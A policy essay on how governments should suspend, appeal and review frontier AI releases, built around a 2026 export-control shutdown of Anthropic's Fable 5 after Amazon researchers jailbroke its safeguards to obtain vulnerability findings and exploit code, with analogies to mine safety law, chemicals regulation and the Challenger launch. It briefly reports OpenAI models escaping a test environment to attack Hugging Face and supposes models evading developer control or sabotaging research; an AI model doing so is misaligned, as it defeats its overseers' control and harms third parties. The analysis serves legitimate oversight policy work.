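On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organisations that use it for cyber defence. The two share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Within days, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive took the findings to the Treasury Secretary, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

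The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Sources told Axios that the company had 90 minutes to take the models down (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*). Anthropic couldn't reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its older models on sale.

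Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic said it had seen only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any jailbreak. The government's account comes largely from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

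There was a reasonable case for acting quickly, even on Anthropic's own assumptions. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that the company had judged the model too dangerous for the public without its safeguards. If a jailbreak could easily remove them, Fable 5 might carry much the same risk as a version without safeguards. The dispute was over whether Amazon's technique removed that much.

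The two sides settled the matter through talks. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and could give Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). About 100 organisations regained access, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. Fable 5 stayed unavailable until Anthropic restored public access on July 1, the day after Commerce lifted the controls.

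By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The company also tested older and weaker models and found that every one could reproduce the single exploit. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic describes CAISI's view accurately, that view is awkward for the government, because the old safeguards were the reason for the suspension.

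The case is good evidence that a government can take a hosted model down in hours, and that both sides may settle quickly when a valuable product is offline. It is much weaker evidence about appeals, because no reviewer had formally objected before the launch, no independent body ruled on Amazon's report, and the two sides negotiated the models' return. The government also recalled a product already in use rather than holding back one that nobody had used yet.

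Anthropic could have filed a formal appeal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756*, which is part of the export rules, gives a company 45 days to ask the Under Secretary who heads the bureau to reconsider the bureau's action. The Under Secretary must decide within "a reasonable time", and the action remains in force meanwhile unless the Under Secretary grants a stay. Anthropic would therefore have had to ask the head of the bureau behind the order to suspend it. The company doesn't appear to have tried, and it had a quicker route, since one of its co-founders was meeting Lutnick in person.

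Legion LegalTech, a customer based in San Jose whose software developers include Canadians working from Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes its complaint that competitive ground lost during a suspension "cannot be regained after the fact". The models came back eight days after the company sued.

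The suspension also interrupted safety work. The Next Web reports that the UK AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was evaluating them. Rozenshtein warned that controls on the weights could bar some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. Any interim order should probably exempt people testing or repairing the model, because the dispute takes longer to resolve without them.

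### Rulings that arrive after the model is obsolete

Courts would have taken much longer than 18 days. In Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon, the government acted on February 27 and March 3, 2026, labelling the company a supply chain risk, telling federal agencies to stop using its products and banning defence contractors from doing business with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) about six months later. The judge described the record the government had submitted to justify its actions as "slim".

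Fable 5 was Anthropic's newest public model of its class for only about three months. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* dates the launch of its successor, Fable 5.1, to September. Measured against a three-month run, even fairly quick decisions use up a large share of the time when a model is most valuable:

| Time until a decision | Where the figure comes from | Share of a three-month run |
|---|---|---|
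| 18 days | The June export controls | 20% |
| 30 days | Rasser's proposed deadline for a written finding | 33% |
| 45 days | The longest provisional order under the FRONTIER Act | 50% |
| About six months | The Pentagon case in the California trial court | All of it |

A late ruling can still be useful, because the next model may have the same safeguards and the same weakness, but only if the order covers that model too. The June letter named only "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. If the dispute had lasted longer, Anthropic might have released a slightly different model under a new name, and Commerce would have had to decide whether to write another letter.

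Delay helps whichever side gets its way while an appeal is pending. If an appeal automatically puts the model back on sale, a developer that earns $20 million a day from it gains $3.6 billion from a six-month appeal that it is certain to lose. If the model stays off sale, officials have little reason to hurry and may get what they want without having to defend the order. A rule about appeals therefore needs a deadline for the decision, as well as a default for whether the model stays on sale until then.

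### Three ways to treat an appeal

The law could make the stay automatic, so that filing an appeal suspends the order. It could rule out stays, so that the order applies until somebody overturns it. Or it could let a judge decide in each case, which is how US courts usually handle requests to suspend a federal agency's decision.

The leading case is *Nken v. Holder* (2009), in which a man from Cameroon asked to stay in the United States while he challenged his deportation. The Supreme Court set out four questions for the judge:

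1. Has the person asking for the stay made a strong showing that they are likely to win?
2. Will they suffer irreparable harm without a stay?
3. Would a stay substantially harm the other parties?
4. Where does the public interest lie?

The first two matter most, and the last two merge when the government is the opponent.

Suppose officials have blocked the model in the biological-weapons example and the developer asks a court to suspend the block. Because the evidence is inconclusive, the developer will struggle to make a strong showing that it is likely to win, especially if the court defers to the agency. It can prove that it is losing sales, and it may not be able to recover the lost revenue from the government later. But the judge would have to weigh that money against some chance of a mass-casualty attack. Under the *Nken* test, the model would probably remain blocked.

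The Pentagon dispute suggests how a court might reason. Anthropic challenged two designations, made under different statutes, in two courts. In California, the judge found that the company was likely to win on three legal grounds, including retaliation for its speech, and blocked the measures before her. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the other designation without ruling on the merits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces part of the April 8 order.

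The appeals court weighed the harm to Anthropic against the problem of judges interfering in how the military gets what it needs. It described the harm to Anthropic as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", quoted in MLex's *Anthropic denied emergency stay of DoD supply chain risk designation* (2026). A release dispute involves no military supplier, so the government's interest would be different, but a court could describe the developer's interest in exactly the same words.

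A judge who thinks a stay is too dangerous can still hear the case sooner. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the court accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, and responded by setting oral argument for May 19, less than six weeks away.

A stay can also depend on questions unrelated to safety. When someone abroad sends a prompt to Fable 5, the model never leaves Anthropic's servers, so it is doubtful, according to the Harvard Law Review essay, that this counts as an export. The regulation Commerce cited covers military-intelligence uses by users from particular countries, but the order covered every foreign national. Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible but noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law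 may not cover it. A judge who agreed with the critics could have put Fable 5 back on sale without considering the jailbreak.

Secrecy makes the first *Nken* question harder for the developer. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that letters of this kind are private and normally restrict dealings with specific companies or buyers. If a case reaches court, the export rules let the government show classified evidence to the judge alone. When it does, the developer has to argue that it will probably win without having seen that evidence.

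### Machine guards, coal mines and wind turbines

US law has opposite rules for mines and other workplaces on whether a hazard must be fixed while the employer contests a citation. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, an employer has 15 working days to contest a citation. If the contest is in good faith, the time allowed for fixing the hazard doesn't start until an independent review commission issues a final order. A factory cited for running a press without a guard can keep running it that way while the case continues. For an imminent danger, the Labor Department can ask a federal court to intervene immediately.

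Under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, a mine operator must fix a hazard by the inspector's deadline even if it contests the citation. If it misses the deadline without good reason, the inspector can order miners out of the affected area. If the danger is imminent, the inspector can clear the area immediately, without involving a judge.

The available figures measure litigation more than injuries. After Congress raised mine penalties in 2006, the share of violations that operators contested rose from under a tenth to about a quarter by 2009, and the backlog passed 16,000 cases in early 2010. Contesting a violation delayed the fine but not the repair. It also delayed tougher sanctions for repeat offenders, because until 2013 the mine agency counted only violations that had become final. Operators had good reason to contest anything they could delay by doing so, and AI developers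 would have the same reason.

It's harder to say how many injuries either rule prevents. Comparing injury rates wouldn't isolate the effect of the appeal rule, because mines are more dangerous than most workplaces and inspectors visit them far more often. Bills that would make other employers fix serious hazards while they appeal have repeatedly failed in Congress.

Both statutes mostly deal with repairs, and the business usually keeps operating while it makes them. The closest AI equivalent is an order to patch a model or restrict some of its uses. The mine rule suits such an order well because the developer can comply first and argue afterwards without losing much. An order to withdraw the whole model is more like clearing the mine, which the law reserves largely for imminent dangers and for operators that haven't fixed a known problem.

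Under section 80 of Germany's Code of Administrative Court Procedure, a formal objection or lawsuit against an official decision normally triggers an automatic stay, which suspends the decision. This can help either side. A neighbour can suspend a factory's permit by challenging it, and the factory can suspend an order to close in the same way.

Applied to AI, the German rule would hold back a model while a reviewer appealed against the regulator's clearance, and would keep a model on sale while the developer appealed against a ban. A reviewer might not be able to appeal, though, because someone who challenges a decision in Germany must usually claim that it affects their own rights. A factory's neighbour can claim this, but a private evaluator of an AI model probably couldn't unless the legislature gave evaluators a special right to appeal.

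This rule has important exceptions. Tax demands and urgent police measures take effect despite an objection. An authority can also order any decision to take effect immediately if it explains in writing why the public interest or a party's overriding interest requires this, and a court can reverse that order. Other statutes remove the automatic stay for whole classes of project. A neighbour's objection no longer suspends a building permit or, since 2020, a permit for an onshore wind turbine more than 50 metres tall. The legislature made both changes to speed up construction, and AI developers would surely ask for an exception on similar grounds.

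### Unreleased models, models on sale and published weights

For an unreleased model, the effect of a stay depends on the default that applied before the appeal. If the law forbids release without a regulator's clearance, suspending the regulator's refusal doesn't help the developer, because it still has no clearance. The developer would need a court to order the regulator to allow the release, which is a bigger step than suspending a decision. If the law instead allows release unless the regulator issues a ban, suspending the ban lets the developer release the model immediately.

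A legislature that chooses a blocking default has therefore largely decided what happens during the appeal. Blocking the model during the appeal is easier to defend before launch than after, because no customer relies on the model yet, most can keep using its predecessor, and the loss falls mainly on the developer. An unreleased model should probably stay unreleased during the appeal, provided the appeal has a short, enforceable deadline.

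Once a model is on sale, a block also hurts people who had no part in the dispute. In a note to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned of interruptions to internal tools, sales platforms and code-management systems that call the models automatically. It advised companies to find every such connection, and to check contracts and internal policies before switching models.

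Some of the damage lasts after the model returns. An article in Lawfare describes a loss of trust among AI users around the world that will be hard to repair. A Japanese lab, Sakana, advertised its model as having frontier capability without the risk of export controls, and the US defence contractor Palantir urged customers to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". If customers respond to recalls by moving to models that nobody can recall, a government that often recalls models will be able to recall fewer of the models people use.

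Leaving the model up is also risky, since anyone can try the disputed attack during the appeal, and people may learn where to look from publicity about the dispute. For a model on sale, the mine rule seems the best of these rules. The developer would have to fix or restrict the disputed function during the appeal, and the whole model would go offline only if no narrower measure worked or the developer refused to adopt one.

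The rule should be stricter when a developer plans to publish a model's weights. If a court suspends a block and the developer publishes the weights before the appeal is decided, winning the appeal will do the government little good. The block should therefore stay in force until the appeal ends. The developer may lose months, but it can still publish afterwards if it wins.

### Use inside the company

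A developer whose release is blocked may still be free to use the model internally to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Axios that unreleased models can be misused internally or leak to adversaries. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment, so a ban on releasing them would not have prevented the attack.

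The June order did restrict use inside Anthropic, but by nationality. An American engineer could keep using Fable 5, while a Canadian colleague could not. This distinction comes from export law, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. It has little to do with whether the model's safeguards work.

How much internal use matters depends on the objection. In the biological-weapons example, the reviewer worries about what strangers could extract through the public service. A few hundred identifiable employees pose a much smaller risk, and some of them need the model to find out why the company's testers missed the attack. But if the reviewer thinks the model might evade its developer's control or sabotage research, the danger may be greatest inside the company, where the model has access to valuable code and computers.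 Blocking release would then leave much of the disputed risk in place.

Internal use also changes both sides' stakes in the appeal. A developer that can keep building with the blocked model loses revenue but little research time, so a long appeal hurts it less. By the time the appeal ends, the developer may have used the model to train a more capable successor that no reviewer has examined, even though the rule was meant to slow things down until someone had checked.

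If all internal use were banned, nobody could test or repair the model. The order could exempt that work but limit it to named staff on isolated computers and require them to keep logs. A reviewer from outside the company would have to check the logs, because developers would be tempted to describe ordinary research as safety testing.

Toner would rely less on release as a checkpoint. She suggests regularly assessing the most capable models inside each company, perhaps every quarter, partly because commercial pressure makes tests required before a launch likely to be rushed. Reviewers could then object months before a launch, and some appeals might be finished by the launch date. Quarterly checks could still miss a model that a company trains and starts using between checks.

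### Limited access, new safeguards and orders that expire

A limited release would reduce most of these problems. In June, the government restored Mythos 5 first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. That order makes sense if the danger comes from unknown users, because Mythos 5 went back to vetted cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5. A developer could similarly keep a disputed model available to customers it knows well and can monitor.

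OpenAI accepted a limit of this kind without any order. Wingrove and Metz report that, after a request from the administration, OpenAI said it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. It said this on the day Commerce partly cleared Mythos 5. According to Nextgov, the company called this the best path to wider availability but did not want such reviews to become the long-term default. Unlike an order, a request cannot be appealed or suspended by a judge, and it has no expiry date. A statute could address this by requiring officials to put any such request in writing and, within a few days, either turn it into a formal order or drop it.

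A developer can also limit the model by subject instead of by customer. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead. The developer in the biological-weapons example could send every biology question to an older model during the appeal and leave the rest of the service unchanged. But the reviewer's attack spread a request over many harmless-looking conversations, so a filter for obviously dangerous questions would miss it. The developer would have to divert a wide range of ordinary biology questions, and students and researchers would get worse answers until the dispute ended.

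The restriction may still be worth its cost. Suppose it costs $2 million a day, a tenth of the cost of withdrawing the model, and prevents 80% of the harm that a later recall would not prevent. With the earlier figure of $5 billion for that harm, the restriction prevents $4 billion if the reviewer is right. Keeping it for 180 days costs $360 million, which is worthwhile if the reviewer has more than a 9% chance of being right. A full hold of the same length is worthwhile only if that chance is more than 72%.

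Going from the restriction to a full hold would prevent at most another $1 billion in losses. Over 180 days it would cost an extra $3.24 billion, so on these figures it would not be worth adding, whatever the chance. Over 30 days the extra cost is $540 million, and a full hold would be worth adding if the chance were above 54%. The reviewer may also dispute the 80% figure, which makes it the weak point in this calculation.

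New safeguards are the most attractive interim measure for a developer because they let the whole product return. But as with the patch in the biological-weapons example, a classifier that stops one reported technique may not stop another. Outsiders can't tell whether officials were satisfied about jailbreaks of Fable 5 in general or only about Amazon's.

Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, would match the remedy to the problem. A narrow jailbreak would call for a patch and monitoring. If a model gave moderate help to people misusing it, the developer would have to narrow access and keep better logs. If users could get around the safeguards on a high-risk capability, temporary restrictions would follow, and an acute threat to national security would lead to an emergency order. He argues that this approach would have given officials in June intermediate options between doing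 nothing and switching off two models worldwide.

His emergency procedure begins with a 72-hour review, followed by a temporary order. The agency must then get independent validation and write a finding within 30 days, or the order lapses. Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act also have temporary orders that lapse, so people who disagree about much else support the idea.

Three days is very short for a safety review. Rasser replies that the agency would only be checking a specific claim against its pre-launch test results. That would have worked well for Amazon's report. Evaluators could have run the technique on Fable 5, tried the same tasks on weaker models and learned within days whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new.

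The procedure fits the biological-weapons example less well. In 72 hours the agency could confirm that the reviewer's attack had worked and that the patch now stopped it. It could not determine whether someone would find another attack next month, and it might know little more after 30 days. The agency would then have to let the order lapse or write a finding based on judgment. For a hosted model, letting the order lapse may be acceptable if the restrictions on biology stay in place and the agency can act again on new evidence. For open weights, it would be a poor rule, because the developer could publish them if an official missed the deadline by a day, and the agency could not undo the release.

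## How the default changes what developers must prove

Requiring developers to prove that their models are safe does little if the requirement applies only after an official opens a case. US chemicals law worked roughly this way for 40 years. In the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, Congress declared that manufacturers should be responsible for developing data on their chemicals' effects. But a company could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), unless the agency acted. Mondaq's *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* notes that companies didn't have to generate new safety data before notifying the agency. Congress reversed the default in 2016, so the EPA has now reviewed new chemicals under both rules.

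### Four combinations of the two burdens

A law can assign the burden of proof and the burden of action separately, which gives four combinations. In the biological-weapons example, where the evidence stays inconclusive, they end like this:

| | The release waits for a ruling | The release goes ahead unless the regulator acts |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer must prove safety** | The model stays off sale, whether or not anyone rules | The model is on sale until an official hears the case, then comes off |
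| **The regulator must prove danger** | The model stays off sale until an official rules, then goes on sale | The model is on sale, whether or not anyone rules |

ARI's ordinary hold puts both burdens on the developer, while Anthropic's leaked draft bill puts both on the government.

US pesticide law makes the manufacturer prove safety, but the regulator has to act first. If the EPA proposes to cancel a pesticide's registration, the manufacturer can demand a hearing, where it must persuade the agency that the product should stay on the market. The pesticide normally remains on sale in the meantime. Under a similar rule, the developer in the example would launch on schedule. If an official opened a case six months later, the developer would probably lose, because it couldn't show that the patch would stop the next attack. But attackers would already have had six months with the model, and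 the developer would have had a reason to avoid any test that might attract an official's attention.

The reverse combination makes the developer wait for a ruling but lets the official refuse only with proof that the model is dangerous. If the official finds the evidence inconclusive, the model goes on sale, so an official who wants to keep it off the market does better by never ruling.

When both burdens fall on the same side, a ruling on inconclusive evidence doesn't change the outcome. When they fall on different sides, the outcome depends on whether an official rules at all, so one side always benefits from delay.

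### What each side must show after an objection

The burden can also shift during a dispute. Lawyers distinguish the duty to produce some evidence from the duty to persuade the decision-maker. At a pesticide hearing, EPA must present a case for cancellation before the manufacturer has to persuade the decision-maker against it.

An AI regulator could similarly require the reviewer to first give a reason that others can check. The reviewer in the example could point to the attack it found. A reviewer who could report only unease would not meet this requirement, and OpenAI's testers might not have met it with their concerns about the GPT-4o update. The requirement should be less strict if the developer restricted the reviewer's access.

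If an unresolved objection blocked deployment by default, the developer would have to answer that objection, but not defend the whole safety case again. For example, if a reviewer found an attack that works by splitting up a request, the developer could explain why its testers missed it, hire a new team to try other ways of splitting up a request, or show that a successful attacker would learn nothing useful. The developer couldn't just point out that the reviewer hasn't found a second attack, because that would shift the burden of proof back to the reviewer.

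How sure the official has to be may matter more than who bears the burden of proof. Suppose an official hears both sides and thinks there is a 70% chance that the safeguards are adequate. If the standard is "more likely than not", the developer wins whether it has to prove the safeguards adequate or the regulator has to prove them inadequate. Under that standard, moving the burden changes the result only when the official is almost exactly undecided. But the developer would lose if it had to make the official 90% sure.

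In the earlier cost calculation, a 30-day hold breaks even when the objection has a 12% chance of being right. This implies that the developer should have to make the official at least 88% sure that the objection is wrong, or 94% sure for published weights.

Senators argued over the same point for chemicals in March 2026. In the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *A Legislative Hearing to Examine a Discussion Draft* (2026), Senator Alex Padilla objected to a proposal that would let EPA restrict a new chemical only if it was more likely than not to create an unreasonable risk. He said EPA would then be powerless against a chemical with a 45% chance of causing cancer in pregnant women. Richard Engler, a chemist who spent 17 years at EPA and testified for an industry coalition, replied that EPA currently wants something like 99% confidence before it clears a chemical without restrictions.

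Both men were complaining about the standard of proof, so shifting the burden of proof alone would satisfy neither of them. If the manufacturer of Padilla's chemical had to prove that the chemical was more likely safe than not, it would succeed, because the chemical has a 55% chance of being safe.

### The night before the Challenger launch

People can reverse a burden of proof without changing any rule. NASA's preflight reviews normally required engineers and contractors to show that the space shuttle was ready to fly. On January 27, 1986, the evening before Challenger's last flight, those who doubted that it was ready had to show that it was not.

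Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, feared that the forecast cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints. Thiokol recommended in writing against launching below 53°F, the temperature on the coldest previous flight. Managers at NASA's Marshall center challenged this in a teleconference. The evidence was inconclusive because hot gas had leaked past the seals on a warm flight as well as on the coldest one.

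Thiokol's managers then left the call to talk among themselves. According to a case study from the Online Ethics Center, a manager whom the engineers had persuaded to oppose the launch reversed himself under pressure from NASA and his own company. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, blames that private discussion in *Ethical Decisions* for the decision to launch without restrictions. He told the presidential commission on the accident that the engineers had been expected to prove beyond doubt that launching was unsafe, the opposite of the usual practice. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people on board died.

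The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* called the decision to launch flawed. The officials who made it didn't know that Thiokol had recommended against it in writing or that the company's engineers still objected. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

The commission also found that all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below had shown O-ring damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. That evening the participants had compared only the flights with damage, which hid the pattern. If the managers who wanted to launch had been required to show that the seals would work in the cold, they would have had a reason to look at every flight, and would have found none as cold as the one they were planning.

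One disaster can't show how often objecting engineers are right, because no commission investigates the launches that succeed despite an engineer's doubts. Waiting for a warmer day would also have cost NASA far less than a month's hold costs an AI developer. The more useful lesson is that a launch date and an important customer were enough to shift the burden of proof onto the engineers, without the officials at the top finding out. An AI law that puts the burden on developers could guard against this by requiring the reviewer's objection to reach the final decision-maker in the reviewer's own words.

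### Whether developers would have to prove a negative

Developers can complain that a blocking default requires them to prove the impossible. Nobody can prove that no jailbreak exists, because another attack might work even after many have failed.

The usual reply is that a safety case makes a bounded claim. The developer might argue that the chance of a successful attack is below a stated level, for stated kinds of attacker, as long as the company runs the service and monitors it. Tests can support a claim like that. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, the probability that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

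p ≈ 3/n

If 300 attempts all fail, the developer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 100 such attempts would succeed. Showing that the success rate is below 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million failed attempts.

The calculation assumes attackers will use the same range of methods as the testers, but the reviewer in the biological-weapons example did not assume this. So although a bounded claim replaces an unanswerable question with one people can investigate, the reviewer can still doubt that the tests covered the right attacks. The developer could narrow the claim further, perhaps to a few hundred vetted customers, but then it would no longer justify a public launch.

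TSCA also uses a bounded standard. To clear a new chemical without restrictions, EPA must find that it is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk" in its intended, known or reasonably foreseen uses. Engler told the senators that EPA interprets foreseen uses so broadly that only chemicals with low hazard to both health and the environment escape restriction. He compared this to making every swimmer use a shark cage because sharks and swimmers are both in the ocean. He said that Congress considered and rejected a stricter standard in 2016, but that EPA applied something close to it anyway.

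EPA's own figures partly support the idea that a standard can drift without any change in the law. *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* shows that, of the chemicals it ruled on, the agency cleared 77% without restrictions in fiscal year 2019 and 19% in 2023. The chemicals may have differed between those years, but the administration had also changed. Engler puts the share with some restriction at 85 to 90%, which includes separate rules on new uses that EPA can attach even to a chemical it considers unlikely to be risky.

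But EPA rarely refused a chemical outright. Between June 2016 and April 2025 it completed 2,267 reviews and barred the chemical from sale in only 23, at least until the company did more testing. A court later threw out nine of those 23 orders. Companies that couldn't prove their chemicals safe mostly had to accept conditions. In the biological-weapons example, an AI regulator could likewise clear the model on the condition that the developer block most biology questions.

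Conditions work only if somebody can enforce them. At the hearing, Senator John Curtis said that once a chemical is on EPA's inventory, the agency has limited power to confine it to the uses the company described, so reviewers have to consider a wide range of possible uses. A developer that publishes its model's weights likewise has limited power to restrict how the model is used. A developer that hosts its model can keep many of the promises in a bounded claim because it still controls who uses the model and for what.

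### What happened when Congress switched the default

EPA (2016) wrote that the amendments had fundamentally changed its review by requiring it to make a finding on every new chemical before the chemical could go to market. Previously, it had made formal risk determinations on about 20% of submissions and "dropped" the other 80%.

Michal Freedhoff helped negotiate the 2016 law and later ran EPA's chemicals office under President Biden. She told the senators that EPA sometimes dropped a chemical because it was reasonably confident the chemical was safe, and sometimes because the 90 days ran out before it could act. EPA's statistics don't separate the two. Many of these chemicals never reached the market. According to EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*, companies filed 40,151 full notices but reported starting production only about 14,200 times.

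| | 1979 to June 2016 | June 2016 to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| If EPA has made no decision by the deadline | The company may start production | The company must wait |
| Notices counted | 40,151 filed | 2,267 completed |
| Restricted by an order or a rule on new uses | 8% | At least 44% |
| Withdrawn by the company | 5%, when facing EPA action | 21%, for any reason |

The table overstates the effect of the switch because EPA had already become stricter by the end of the old system. In fiscal years 2013 to 2015, it issued orders and new-use rules equal to about 26% of the notices filed, though some of the rules may have covered chemicals from earlier years. So the share with restrictions probably rose from about a quarter to nearly a half, or somewhat more if new-use rules for otherwise unrestricted chemicals count.

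Reviews also became very slow. GAO, the congressional watchdog, found that EPA typically met the 90-day deadline less than 10% of the time for reviews completed from 2017 to 2022. Between 53 and 90% of these 1,163 reviews took at least 181 days, according to the National Law Review. The American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) counts 453 new chemicals still under review in May 2026, of which 416 were past the deadline and 307 had waited more than a year. The old system left no comparable backlog, because a company could go ahead once the deadline passed.

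The council, which represents chemical manufacturers, argues that the delays push research and production abroad, and points to a fall in submissions. Companies filed about 617 full premanufacture notices a year from 2010 to 2015, but only 167 in 2024. However, filings fell from 371 to 178 in fiscal year 2019 alone, just as EPA raised its standard fee from $2,500 to $16,000. The new default probably explains only part of the decline.

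The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) blames industry for most of the delay and argues that the 2016 law put the safety finding ahead of the 90-day deadline. EDF is right that a missed deadline no longer lets a chemical through, but EPA still has a deadline to meet. By EPA's count, 136 of the 427 notices pending on April 1, 2025, about a third, were waiting on the companies. In 55 cases the companies owed information, and in 81 they hadn't signed an order. Companies may also have caused some of the delay in the other cases, since EPA has to redo its assessments when they send new information late.

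EPA blamed its delays in reviewing chemicals on a shortage of staff and money. GAO didn't fully accept that explanation. Borst (2025) reports in *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays* that GAO faulted the agency for having no standardized review process. In *EPA’s New Chemicals Program Could Improve Safety If Better Managed*, GAO warns that delays could favor existing chemicals over new ones that may be safer. A hold on a new AI model has the same weakness if its predecessor stays on sale with worse safeguards.

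None of these figures measures how much illness the new default prevented. Freedhoff suggested that the 2016 rules might have prevented some past contamination if they had existed from the start. But several of the best-known pollutants, including PCBs and the solvent trichloroethylene, were in use well before 1976, so a rule for new chemicals would not have covered them.

### The 2026 proposals to loosen the chemicals law

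The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would keep the rule that a new chemical must wait for EPA's finding but would make EPA prove more. To restrict a chemical because it may be risky, EPA would have to find that an unreasonable risk was more likely than not to occur. A lack of information would no longer justify an order by itself, and EPA could choose whether to issue one. If EPA missed a deadline, it would have to explain why in writing, and the chemical would apparently still have to wait.

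This is close to the combination in which the release waits but the regulator must prove danger. In the biological-weapons example, the evaluator that had finished only half its tests would have to show that the model was probably dangerous, even though its complaint was that it hadn't had time to find out. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse raised this problem about similar wording in the Senate's draft, and Freedhoff agreed that EPA might face the question before it had enough data to answer it.

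Senators also disagreed about whether the Senate draft would restore the old default. Padilla feared that it would let chemicals through when an understaffed EPA missed a deadline. Freedhoff said that any provision letting chemicals into commerce before EPA finished its review would return to the 1976 law. Bergeson & Campbell, the law firm where Engler works, interprets the draft differently. In *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review*, the firm finds no route to market without a completed review, except possibly through a "stewardship" pathway that would authorize a chemical only for specified uses.

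Whitehouse also worried that a company could ignore EPA's questions until time ran out and then get automatic approval. An AI developer could do the same under any rule that treats silence as clearance.

Neither draft has become law, so the 2016 default remains in force. SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026) reports that more than 30 scientists, health professionals and advocates warned in August against weakening the act. Bergeson's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports that Congress postponed the amendments as the midterm elections approached and extended EPA's power to charge fees only until December 11. After the elections, Aidala wrote in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (2026) that Congress might still renew the fees before the end of the session but was unlikely to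 make larger changes.

### When the regulator has too few staff

EPA estimates that having to rule on every chemical increased its workload about fivefold. The agency complained that its budget for the program stayed essentially flat for six years, according to the National Law Review. EPA completed 216 full notices in fiscal year 2024. At that rate, the 427 pending in April 2025 would take about two years. A frontier model would be obsolete long before a review process with that backlog got to it.

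The default determines who suffers when an AI regulator can't keep up with submissions. Suppose the regulator can review ten models a year and developers submit 15. Under a blocking default, the queue grows by five models a year, and after two years a newly submitted model waits about a year for its review to begin. If models are cleared when the regulator doesn't respond, as they would be under OpenAI's blueprint, every model launches on time, but after two years ten unreviewed models are in public use.

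A blocking default at least makes a shortage of review capacity visible to people with influence, because developers notice when they have to wait for a review. They can count the days, publish the figures and lobby Congress, as the American Chemistry Council does over chemical reviews. People exposed to an unreviewed model usually don't know that nobody checked it, so they are less likely to complain.

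That hasn't produced enough staff at EPA. Freedhoff said in March 2026 that about a quarter of the agency's employees had left in a year, and that the office that administers TSCA had lost about 40 of roughly 360 people. The 2016 law may make the shortage worse, because EPA has to refund a company's fee if the agency misses a deadline and the company didn't cause the delay. Companies have responded to the queue by asking Congress not only to fund the reviews but also to loosen the rules.

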